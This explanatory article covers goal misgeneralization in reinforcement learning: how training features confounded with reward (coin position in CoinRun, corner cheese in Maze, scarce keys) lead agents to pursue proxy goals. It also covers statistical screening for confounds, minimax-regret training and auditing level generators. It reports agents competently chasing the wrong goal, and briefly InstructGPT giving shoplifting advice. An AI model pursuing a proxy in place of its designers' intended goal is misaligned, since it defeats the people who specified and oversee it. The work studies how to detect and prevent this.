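# Finding which training features are confounded with an agent's intended goal

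## What does it mean for a feature to be confounded with an agent's goal?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. A reward function gives it points for certain outcomes, and training adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A feature of the training situations is *confounded* with the program's intended goal when it coincides with reward so closely that pursuing the feature scores as well as pursuing what the designers wanted. Suppose the designers reward reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the course. A program that always runs right gets the same reward as one that seeks the coin, so a program that has mastered the course may have learned either behavior.

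Researchers have observed this in CoinRun, a simple platform game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The *agent* is the program that plays the game, and its *policy* is the rule that turns what is on the screen into a move. Each *level* is one training situation, and a *level generator* produces levels by making random choices under fixed rules. The *training distribution* is the set of levels the generator can produce, weighted by how often it produces each one. A *distribution shift* occurs when the agent later meets levels from a different distribution.

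*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, an agent started at the left of each CoinRun level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training the agent on 100,000 such levels, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

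An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the number of coins an agent collects is little evidence by itself that it responds to them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would catch it anyway. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have kept some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found hardly any influence. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

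### Neither incompetence nor a wrong reward

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue and what a correct reward function rewards. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues some other goal. "Goal" here describes behavior. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when they can view its behavior as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it.

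One example shows how this differs from incompetence. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which leaves an agent with a score near zero. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, ending far below zero, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

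Improving an agent also affects the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one internal model of how the world works and another of what brings reward. A better model of the world should fix some incompetence, but it makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing if its model of reward is mistaken.

Langosco and colleagues offered a formal criterion for telling the two apart. Take the record of an agent's moves, τ, and ask how probable it is under two explanations. On the first, an agent chose the moves in order to maximize some reward function R. Since nobody knows which R, one averages over a set of possibilities:

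p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the weight that each reward function receives beforehand. On the second explanation a "device" made the moves, meaning a policy that reacts to what is in front of it without pursuing a goal, and one averages over devices in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first explanation beats the second on average. The researchers tried this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the place where the goal used to be, the probability of an agent came out at 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, it was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger, and in CoinRun they used a cruder measure: dying or getting stuck counted as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as a failure of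 goal.

A badly written reward function can also produce an unwanted goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers or users give the system is an imperfect stand-in for the one they have in mind. The remark by Langosco and colleagues on the difference also suggests a practical check, which is to see how the reward function would score the unwanted behavior. If the reward is wrong, the behavior scores highly, whereas an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun scores nothing for doing so.

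In goal misgeneralization, feedback can be ambiguous even when every piece of it is correct. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. Her true preferences are weights of −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. In one of the two choices the assistant sees, she takes a nonstop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights score these at −10, −12 and −13, so the nonstop flight wins. Weights of +1, −5 and +2, which describe somebody who likes expensive night flights, give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight wins. The second choice has the same pattern. In both, every alternative had a stop, so Alice's dislike of stops was enough to decide the choice, and the data didn't determine the other two weights. An assistant that happens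 to learn the second set of weights books the worst flight available in the test.

The check is harder to apply when nobody knows what the reward would have been. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" scored as well in training as the intended goal. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation is right. The difference matters because separating confounded features does not fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

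### Two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization to arise. First, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves and can't competently pursue any goal in a new level. Second, some other reward function must correlate with the intended one across the training distribution but not after the shift. The need for a correlation in training is almost a matter of logic, because the agent scored well there, so whatever it pursues must have gone with reward.

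Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks require varied training and complex environments contain many features that accompany success. But meeting them doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. The same CoinRun levels could have produced an agent that chases coins. When two policies score equally well, which one emerges depends on chance and on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal, or that offer success more often.

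*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. The paper proves that the method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This lemma shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. It assumes that the method treats equally good agents alike, whereas real methods favor some over others, which can make the failure more or less likely.

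Exact ambiguity is also not necessary for misgeneralization. A *distinguishing level* is one in which optimal pursuit of the proxy can fall short of the intended goal. A training set with even one such level no longer meets the definition of exact ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues use. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy that follows the proxy can still pass training if distinguishing levels are rare enough.

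### What a proxy can be built on

A *candidate proxy* is a goal that is based on a confounded feature and that the agent may have learned instead of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to elicit different kinds of candidate proxies.

In a second game, Maze, the goal was confounded with a place instead of a direction like CoinRun's "move right". The agent is a mouse that must reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

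In another version of Maze, the rewarded object, a yellow diagonal line, appeared in a random spot each time, so its position was no longer confounded with the goal. Its color and shape still were, because the object was always both yellow and a line. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went for the gem. The training levels fit both goals, so this choice is misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

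In the last game, Keys and Chests, keys are useful only for opening chests. Each chest opened earns a reward and uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that focused on collecting the scarce keys did well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Confounding can be partial, as it was in training here, because collecting a key earned no reward by itself.

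The feature also doesn't have to be visible. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model had to ask the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so asking at least one question before answering was always right. When the model was then given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the agent

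An auditor can check whether such a feature correlates with reward in the training data and whether the trained agent depends on it. This dependence is called *reliance*. Correlation is a property of the levels, so the auditor can look for it before any training, whereas reliance is a property of one particular trained network.

A feature can be correlated with a label in the training data without the trained model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this in text classifiers. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, but this does not show that a model trained on the collection uses the word. To test whether a classifier relied on a feature, *UNMASK*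 used a language model to rewrite examples without the feature while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the classifier became less confident in the associated label. Of ten features that had passed statistical screening, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine. Its successor RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six, and it did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. In a sentiment task, the procedure found correlated features but no reliance on them.

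Agents with the same network and training setup can learn to rely on different features. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified Maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and their ability to navigate the maze stayed mostly intact. A finding about which feature an agent relies on therefore applies only to the agent tested, and a retrained copy has to be tested separately.

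Correlation with reward is still the sensible place to start. An agent that does well in training is very unlikely to be following something unrelated to reward there, so the features that correlate with reward include the ones it might rely on, along with many it does not. Screening for correlation narrows the candidates, and testing for reliance then identifies which of them the agent uses.

### A test can only separate goals that someone has listed

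The direct way to test what an agent relies on is a *decorrelation test*, which separates a candidate proxy from the intended goal to see which one the agent follows. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun separates "get the coin" from "move right", but not "move right" from "go to the wall at the end", because an agent pursuing either of the last two would run past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues considered that the agent's goal might be to reach the wall at the end of the level, so they built levels in which it could pass through that wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and came out on the other side, even though the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. This rules out the wall as the policy's goal. But the agent had also started every level at the left, so an agent trying to get as far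 as possible from the start would behave the same way. A level that starts the agent in the middle, with room on both sides, could help separate moving right from moving away from the start, but researchers have no reason to build one until they have thought of the second goal.

An incomplete list of features can also make a sound experiment misleading. The yellow-line test considered color and shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the behavior to a third feature, the individual color channel. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid alone. An agent that depends on red will detect a yellow gem but have trouble detecting a green line, so it appears to prefer color. An agent that depends on green can detect both objects, and if it takes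 the line, it appears to prefer shape. This explanation was also incomplete, since how an agent chose between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

Running more tests does not help if they all vary the same features. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies the broader problem of predicting from an agent's training what it will pursue in new environments. Its agents were tested on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. The objects differ in color and shape, so the tests can reveal only preferences about color and shape. If an agent had also come to depend on some regularity in the layout of the mazes, that dependence could go undetected in all 276 tests.

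Most of the features that could be confounded with a goal are things that never changed during training, and nothing in the data draws attention to them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, when Alice liked to meet her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice would prefer it" agreed throughout training because there was no pandemic. Few people in 2019 would have listed the absence of a pandemic as a relevant feature. More varied training is a natural remedy for goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

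The formal criterion of Langosco and colleagues also depends on which reward functions someone supplies, because it sums over that set. In the grid experiment, these were simple goals of reaching a particular square. A goal outside the set gets no weight in the calculation, however well it would explain the agent's path.

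## How is confounding with reward measured?

To measure confounding, an auditor puts training data into a table, and the result can depend entirely on what each row represents. A row can describe a whole level, a *state* (the situation at one moment of play) or a *trajectory* (one complete run of the agent through a level). Many features apply to only one of these. The agent's position changes from state to state, so a level has no single value for it. In Keys and Chests, the agent's habit of collecting every key before opening the last chest is a feature of a trajectory and can't be identified from a single state.

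In CoinRun, whether a correlation reveals the confound depends on whether each row of data is a level or a state. The usual correlation coefficient is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. With one row per level, the coin's position is the same in every row, so its standard deviation is zero and the coefficient is undefined. With one row per state, the feature "agent is at the right-hand end" is true exactly when reward arrives, so the correlation is 1. An auditor who uses one row per level should therefore start by listing the features that never vary, because a correlation table will leave them out.

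Neighboring states in a run are nearly identical, so 1,000 states from 100 runs carry much less evidence than 1,000 independent observations. A significance test that assumes the states are independent will exaggerate the evidence. The auditor can avoid this by treating each run as a block.

### Odds ratios and mutual information

Suppose an auditor records ten moments from each of 100 successful CoinRun runs, including the moment when the agent gets the coin. That makes 100 moments with reward and 900 without. The counts below are invented.

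| Feature | Present, reward | Present, no reward | Absent, reward | Absent, no reward | Odds ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is at the right-hand end | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | infinite | 0.469 |
| Agent is in midair | 60 | 300 | 40 | 600 | 3 | 0.019 |
| Background is blue | 20 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 1 | 0 |
| Level has its coin at the right-hand end | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

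The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An *odds ratio* is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another, and a ratio of 1 means no association. When the agent is in midair, the odds of reward are 60 to 300, or 0.2. When it is on the ground, they are 40 to 600, or about 0.067, so the odds ratio is 3.

The odds ratio is the same whichever way one reads the table. *What are the odds you will read this article?* (Hrabač and Trkulja, 2019) shows this with a medical example. In the midair example, the odds of being in midair are 60 to 40 when reward arrives and 300 to 600 when it doesn't, and 1.5 divided by 0.5 is again 3. A ratio of percentages changes with the direction of reading. Reward arrives in 16.7% of midair moments and 6.25% of the others, a ratio of 2.7. Midair moments make up 60% of rewarded moments and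 33% of unrewarded moments, a ratio of 1.8.

The odds ratio can't be calculated for a perfect confound, the kind an auditor most wants to find, because two cells of the table are empty and the calculation divides by zero. The common remedy, according to *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, is to add 0.5 to each cell. For the agent at the right-hand end, this gives about 362,000. Ten times as many moments with the same perfect match would give about 36 million, so the number mostly reflects how much data the auditor collected. Reporting that there were no exceptions in 1,000 moments is more informative.

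*Mutual information* stays finite in such cases. It measures how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H, which is the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. The unit is the bit. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, illustrate it with a fair die. Six equally likely results have an entropy of log₂ 6. Somebody who learns that the roll was even has three results left, with an entropy of log₂ 3, and the difference is exactly 1 bit. For a feature F and reward R,

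I(F; R) = H(R) − H(R | F)

where H(R | F) is the average uncertainty about reward that remains for someone who knows the feature. In the table, reward arrives in 10% of moments, so H(R) is 0.469 bits. Knowing whether the agent is at the right-hand end removes all of that uncertainty, whereas knowing whether it is in midair removes about 4%. These percentages are easier to compare than raw bits, which depend on how rare reward is. If reward arrived only once in 1,000 moments, a perfect confound would be worth just 0.011 bits, less than being in midair is worth here.

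Mutual information also makes no assumption about the shape of a relationship. In a version of CoinRun where the coin is always in the middle of the level and the agent spends equal time on either side, the agent's horizontal position would have no linear correlation with reward, even though it determines reward completely. Mutual information would still detect the relationship, but estimating it takes more data. The most common method sorts the values into bins, and Ince and colleagues warn that small samples bias the result, especially when several features are included at once.

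The estimate also converts into a significance test. Multiplied by 2N ln 2, where N is the number of observations, it becomes the statistic of the *G test* for independence. For the agent in midair this comes to 26.5, whereas unrelated quantities would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. (With ten moments from each run, the true evidence is weaker than that.)

The first and last rows of the table record the same confound. In the last row it is a fact about the level, which is true at every moment, so its mutual information with reward is zero. Mutual information therefore can't detect a confound when the feature never varies. No statistic can separate "agent is at the right-hand end" from "agent touches the coin" in these data, because the two features have the same four counts.

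### Testing many features at once

An auditor may screen hundreds of features, and some will seem associated with reward by chance. A *p-value* is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and reward were unrelated. If an auditor tests 1,000 features that are unrelated to reward and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, the auditor will keep about 50.

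One response is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of findings that are false. *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) writes this rate as the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where R is the number of features that pass and V is the number of those that are unrelated to reward. The usual way to keep the rate below a chosen level q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/M. The features with the k smallest p-values pass.

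Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and five values above 0.2, and q is 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are then 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on, up to 0.050. The third p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the first three features pass, even though the second p-value is above its own threshold. Without any correction, five would pass. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, uses a threshold of 0.005 for every feature, so only one would pass. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes that the two methods have the same threshold for the smallest p-value, but that the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are much larger for the others.

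The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Features of a game often overlap ("near the wall" and "near the right-hand end"), and an auditor may not know whether this condition holds. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any form of dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M, which is about 2.9 for ten features and 7.5 for 1,000. In the example, only one feature would remain significant. Lee and colleagues describe its results as typically conservative.

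A lenient q makes sense in an audit of confounded features because a false candidate leads to one unnecessary test, while a true one dropped at this stage may never be tested. The correction also doesn't filter out associations that are real but weak. An auditor who can generate unlimited levels can make almost any tiny association significant, so its size then matters more than its p-value.

### The reward a proxy would lose

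For goal misgeneralization, a feature's correlation with reward matters less than how much reward an agent would have lost in training by pursuing a goal based on that feature. Being in midair correlates with reward in the table, but an agent that tried to stay in midair would collect few coins, and training would soon eliminate that behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a measure of this lost reward.

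The formal definition of a distinguishing level compares the best policies for the two goals. In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so pursuing the proxy perfectly never loses intended reward. In a *C-distinguishing level*, at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C. *Return* is the total reward in an episode, with later reward counting slightly less, and is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

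The words "at least one" matter in odd cases. Suppose the proxy is "go to the corner", the cheese is elsewhere in the maze, and walls make the corner unreachable. All policies then do equally well on the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing, even though an agent with this proxy might still reach the cheese. If walls make the cheese unreachable instead, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

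Let α be the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing. Formally, C is a lower bound on the loss, but it is simpler to treat it as the loss itself. An agent that loses C in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere then has an average shortfall of αC. For example, suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in 2% of CoinRun levels, and an agent that runs right misses it every time. Then α = 0.02, C = 1 and the average shortfall is 0.02. An agent that seeks coins but dies in one level out of 50 would have about the same score in a training log. If the coin is away from the end in every level after deployment, the agent that runs right gets no reward.

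A proxy can be as hard to detect when C is small as when α is small. An agent that gathers surplus keys before opening the remaining chests still opens them eventually, so it may lose little except time. If it lost 0.04 in half of all levels, its average shortfall would also be 0.02. The product αC is therefore more useful than α alone for ranking candidate proxies.

### What the two theorems establish

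Real training stops before it finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may return any policy whose average training return is within some threshold ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the threshold is optimal for the proxy after deployment and falls short of the intended goal there by more than βC, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment.

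The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, the policy does what is best for the proxy. In distinguishing levels, it does so in a way that is bad for the intended goal. In all other levels, what is best for the proxy is by definition also best for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels, and the policy loses at most 1 in each because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε, so it passes. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

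Like the lemma by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem leaves out inductive biases, so it proves only that misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. An α above ε does not guarantee safety either. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.02, a policy that loses 1 in each distinguishing level fails the standard, but one that loses 0.1 in each has an average shortfall of only 0.002 and passes. Nobody knows the value of ε for an actual training run.

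When α = 0, the theorem applies even to perfect training (ε = 0). The lemma's exact ambiguity is a stricter condition than α = 0, which requires only that every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, not the reverse.

The second theorem concerns *minimax regret* training. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best return possible there. Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes the agent's regret on whichever distribution makes that regret largest. If a policy comes within ε of the minimum, its regret on any distribution of levels from the same space is at most ε. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most ε. Its regret after deployment can't exceed that worst case.

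This result doesn't require anyone to name a proxy, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must be able to observe which level it is in (otherwise the guarantee is weaker), the reward must be correct even in rare levels, and the search must find the levels with the most regret. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of levels that the space doesn't contain.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

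Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the candidate proxy was the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it was a dish that usually lay under the cheese. Their version of Keys and Chests had three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels, and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing levels. They mixed the two kinds of level in fixed proportions, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. Each agent then played 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

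Ordinary training drew fresh levels at random from the mixture. Agents trained this way misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they generalized correctly once α reached about 1%. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so their failures were not simply due to incompetence.

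The regret-based methods used a second program to choose training levels. One method stored 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained the agent on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also made random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the store fills with them even when the generator seldom produces them. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with every regret-based method generalized correctly at an α of 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, its agents generalized correctly in all three environments at every positive α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

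The best possible return in a level is rarely known outside simple mazes. In practice, one can use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level instead. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high return by chance. The estimate of the best return was therefore probably too low, and ACCEL trained on those levels too little.

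Regret-based training also depends on its search being able to reach a distinguishing level. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not the cheese, so at α = 0 they couldn't produce one. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL generalized correctly even at α = 0. Designers didn't need to identify the corner as a proxy, but they did have to let the cheese's position vary.

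The thresholds for ordinary training also depend on how long training lasts and how the agent perceives the features, so α alone cannot predict the outcome. In Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the standard 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match most of the regret-based methods. The standard input had six identical layers marking the dish and one marking the cheese. With only one layer for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α, and extra layers made it much more prone to misgeneralize.

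Langosco and colleagues found a low threshold in CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. For "move right", α was at most 2%, because some randomly placed coins would still be at the end of the level. They tried no smaller positive share, so the threshold in CoinRun could be lower. The same 2% would have been too little for ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a candidate because a few percent of training levels contradict it, at least without evidence from the same kind of environment and agent.

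Langosco and colleagues' Maze experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple threshold. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16, rather than mixing in a few levels with the cheese anywhere. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Yet if we ignore the walls, cheese placed at random in a five-by-five region is in the exact corner in only one level out of 25, so α for the proxy "go to the corner square" is about 96%, far above any threshold in the other experiments.

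The agents had probably learned a slightly different proxy. "Go to the corner region, then look for the cheese" would succeed in all of those training levels, so its α is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they restricted the cheese in their distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner. For every region size they tried, agents given ordinary training did poorly when the cheese could later be anywhere. α therefore depends on the candidate proxy as well as the generator, and it can be high for one version of a proxy and zero for a close variant.

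## How can a level generator be audited?

An auditor can calculate α only for a proxy that is already on a list of candidates. When a program generates the training levels, its code is a good place to start the list, because it shows which features never vary. The audit has five steps, in which the *target* is the object or place that brings reward:

1. Read the generator's code and list every random choice it makes.
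2. Mark the features that stay constant and the ones that depend on the target's position.
3. Generate a large sample of levels.
4. Put the features of each level in a table, including how the target relates to everything else in the level.
5. For each feature, write down the goal it suggests and count the levels where pursuing that goal can fall short of the intended one.

### Reading the rules

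An auditor can try the first two steps using only Procgen's published rules. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes what the generator controls in each of the 16 games. In CoinRun, it chooses the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. The coin is on the screen but not on that list, so anyone who compares the two can notice, before training an agent, that the coin's position is fixed.

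Other games have rules that suggest goals too. The last column gives what an auditor might write down in step 5.

| Game | Published rule | Goal the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the far right and the player starts at the far left | Move right |
| Climber | The final platform always has a star | Get to the final platform |
| CaveFlyer | The generator removes paths that do not lead to the goal | Follow any open path |
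| Jumper | A compass on the screen shows the direction and distance to the carrot | Bring the distance on the compass to zero |

Some of these would make better proxies than others. In Climber, an agent must collect every star in the level to get the largest reward. An agent that headed straight for the final platform would often miss stars on other platforms, and training would penalize it. In Jumper, the compass is always right, so no level separates reaching the carrot from bringing the displayed distance to zero, and only a change to the display could separate them.

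A feature can also be constant but useless as a proxy. Traffic Navigation is a game in which eight players must each reach an assigned cell without colliding. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes its level generator in six steps. The generator draws a rectangle between 10 and 20 cells on each side and walls off the edge. For every player, it opens two neighboring cells in the outer wall, which serve as both starting points and possible goals. It then adds blocks of wall, scatters single walls, and checks that players can reach every goal from every start.

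Goals in Traffic Navigation are therefore always in openings at the edge, but "go to an opening" is not an adequate substitute for the intended goal. There are up to 16 such cells, the player starts in one, and only one is that player's goal at any time. An agent pursuing this proxy could stay where it was and earn nothing. A feature shared by every goal can substitute for the intended goal only if it also distinguishes the target from other cells.

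### What belongs in the table

McKee and colleagues also sampled 100,000 Traffic Navigation levels and plotted the number of walls and the share of cells without a wall to show how diverse the levels were. These features suit that purpose, but neither involves the goal, so the plots could not show that goals are always at the edge, no matter how many levels were sampled. An audit needs features that relate the goal to its surroundings, such as its distance and direction from the start, what shares its cell, and whether anything else has its color.

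For a grid version of Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues measured level features such as the straight-line distance and the walking distance between the two flags. These measurements don't capture a regularity that is clear from the generator's rules. The generator puts the red team's base in the first room it finds when searching from the top left, then rotates the left half of the level by 180 degrees to make the right half. A player who knows where its own base is can therefore work out where the enemy flag starts without having seen it. Going to the point opposite its own base would be a good proxy for going to the enemy flag until somebody carried the flag away.

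Software can do part of the screening. *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Xu and Chen, 2021) presents a tool that checks whether a task suits reinforcement learning at all. Xu and Chen reasoned that at least one feature should both predict reward and respond to the agent's actions. Their tool gathers data by acting at random, then trains an ensemble of ten *world models*, which are networks that predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. It measures how much a feature contributes to predicting reward by replacing the feature's values with their average and recording how much worse the predictions become. It measures whether actions affect the feature by shuffling the actions and recording how much the predicted next state changes. A second ensemble, trained on shuffled actions, provides a baseline.

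Xu and Chen tried the tool in seven small constructed environments, and the results matched their expectations in all seven. In two of them, a hidden factor influenced both the features and the reward. Reward arrived 80% of the time when the factor was 1 and 20% when it was 0. The tool correctly reported that the features predicted reward, but changing the features would not have increased it. Xu and Chen list this as a limitation, since it can make an unsolvable task look solvable. An auditor looking for confounds can use this behavior, because a feature that predicts reward without causing it is a candidate.

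The tool has other gaps that matter more for an audit. Like a correlation table, it misses features that never vary, since replacing them with their average changes nothing. When several features carry the same information, the models may use only one, so the rest look irrelevant. Xu and Chen address this by randomly hiding input features during training. The tool also needs data in which reward occurs, and random actions may never reach it. Cobbe and colleagues identified individual levels in eight Procgen games, including CoinRun, where a random agent is extremely unlikely to find any reward.

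### Turning a feature into a count

The exact definition of a distinguishing level requires comparing all the best policies for two goals, so step 5 usually needs a shortcut. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted a level as distinguishing if the cheese was outside the corner. This can overcount but not undercount. Their generator put a wall in each free cell with a probability of 25% and did not check that the mouse could reach the cheese. Levels with unreachable cheese give no evidence against the proxy, but they are still counted if the cheese is outside the corner. The estimate of α is then too high, which makes the proxy look less dangerous than it is.

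Keys and Chests is harder, because the best order for collecting things depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to consider 21,600 sequences of keys and chests to find the highest possible return in one level. They classified levels by the number of keys and chests alone, ignoring the layout. This method would misclassify some levels with ten keys and three chests, such as those where all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests.

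Finding no training levels that contradict a proxy does not show that the agent has learned it. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level. None of those levels contradicted "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin", but when tested, the agent found coins anywhere in the level.

### Filters and shared variables

Random choices that start out independent can become correlated when the generator rejects some of the levels. Suppose a generator puts the target near or far with equal probability, separately chooses few or many walls with equal probability, and rejects any level where the agent can't reach the target. Suppose also that the following shares of levels pass (the numbers are invented):

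| | Few walls | Many walls |
|---|---|---|
| Near target | 100% | 80% |
| Far target | 80% | 20% |

Among the levels that pass, 44% of those with a near target have many walls, compared with 20% of those with a far target. An agent could learn to treat open space as a sign that the target is far away, although no line of code connects the two.

Such constraints are common. Traffic Navigation checks that players can reach every goal, Heist places locks and keys so that the player can solve the level, and Climber leaves out any enemy that would make a level impossible. The auditor can measure a filter's effect by comparing a table built from all the levels the generator draws with one built from the levels it keeps.

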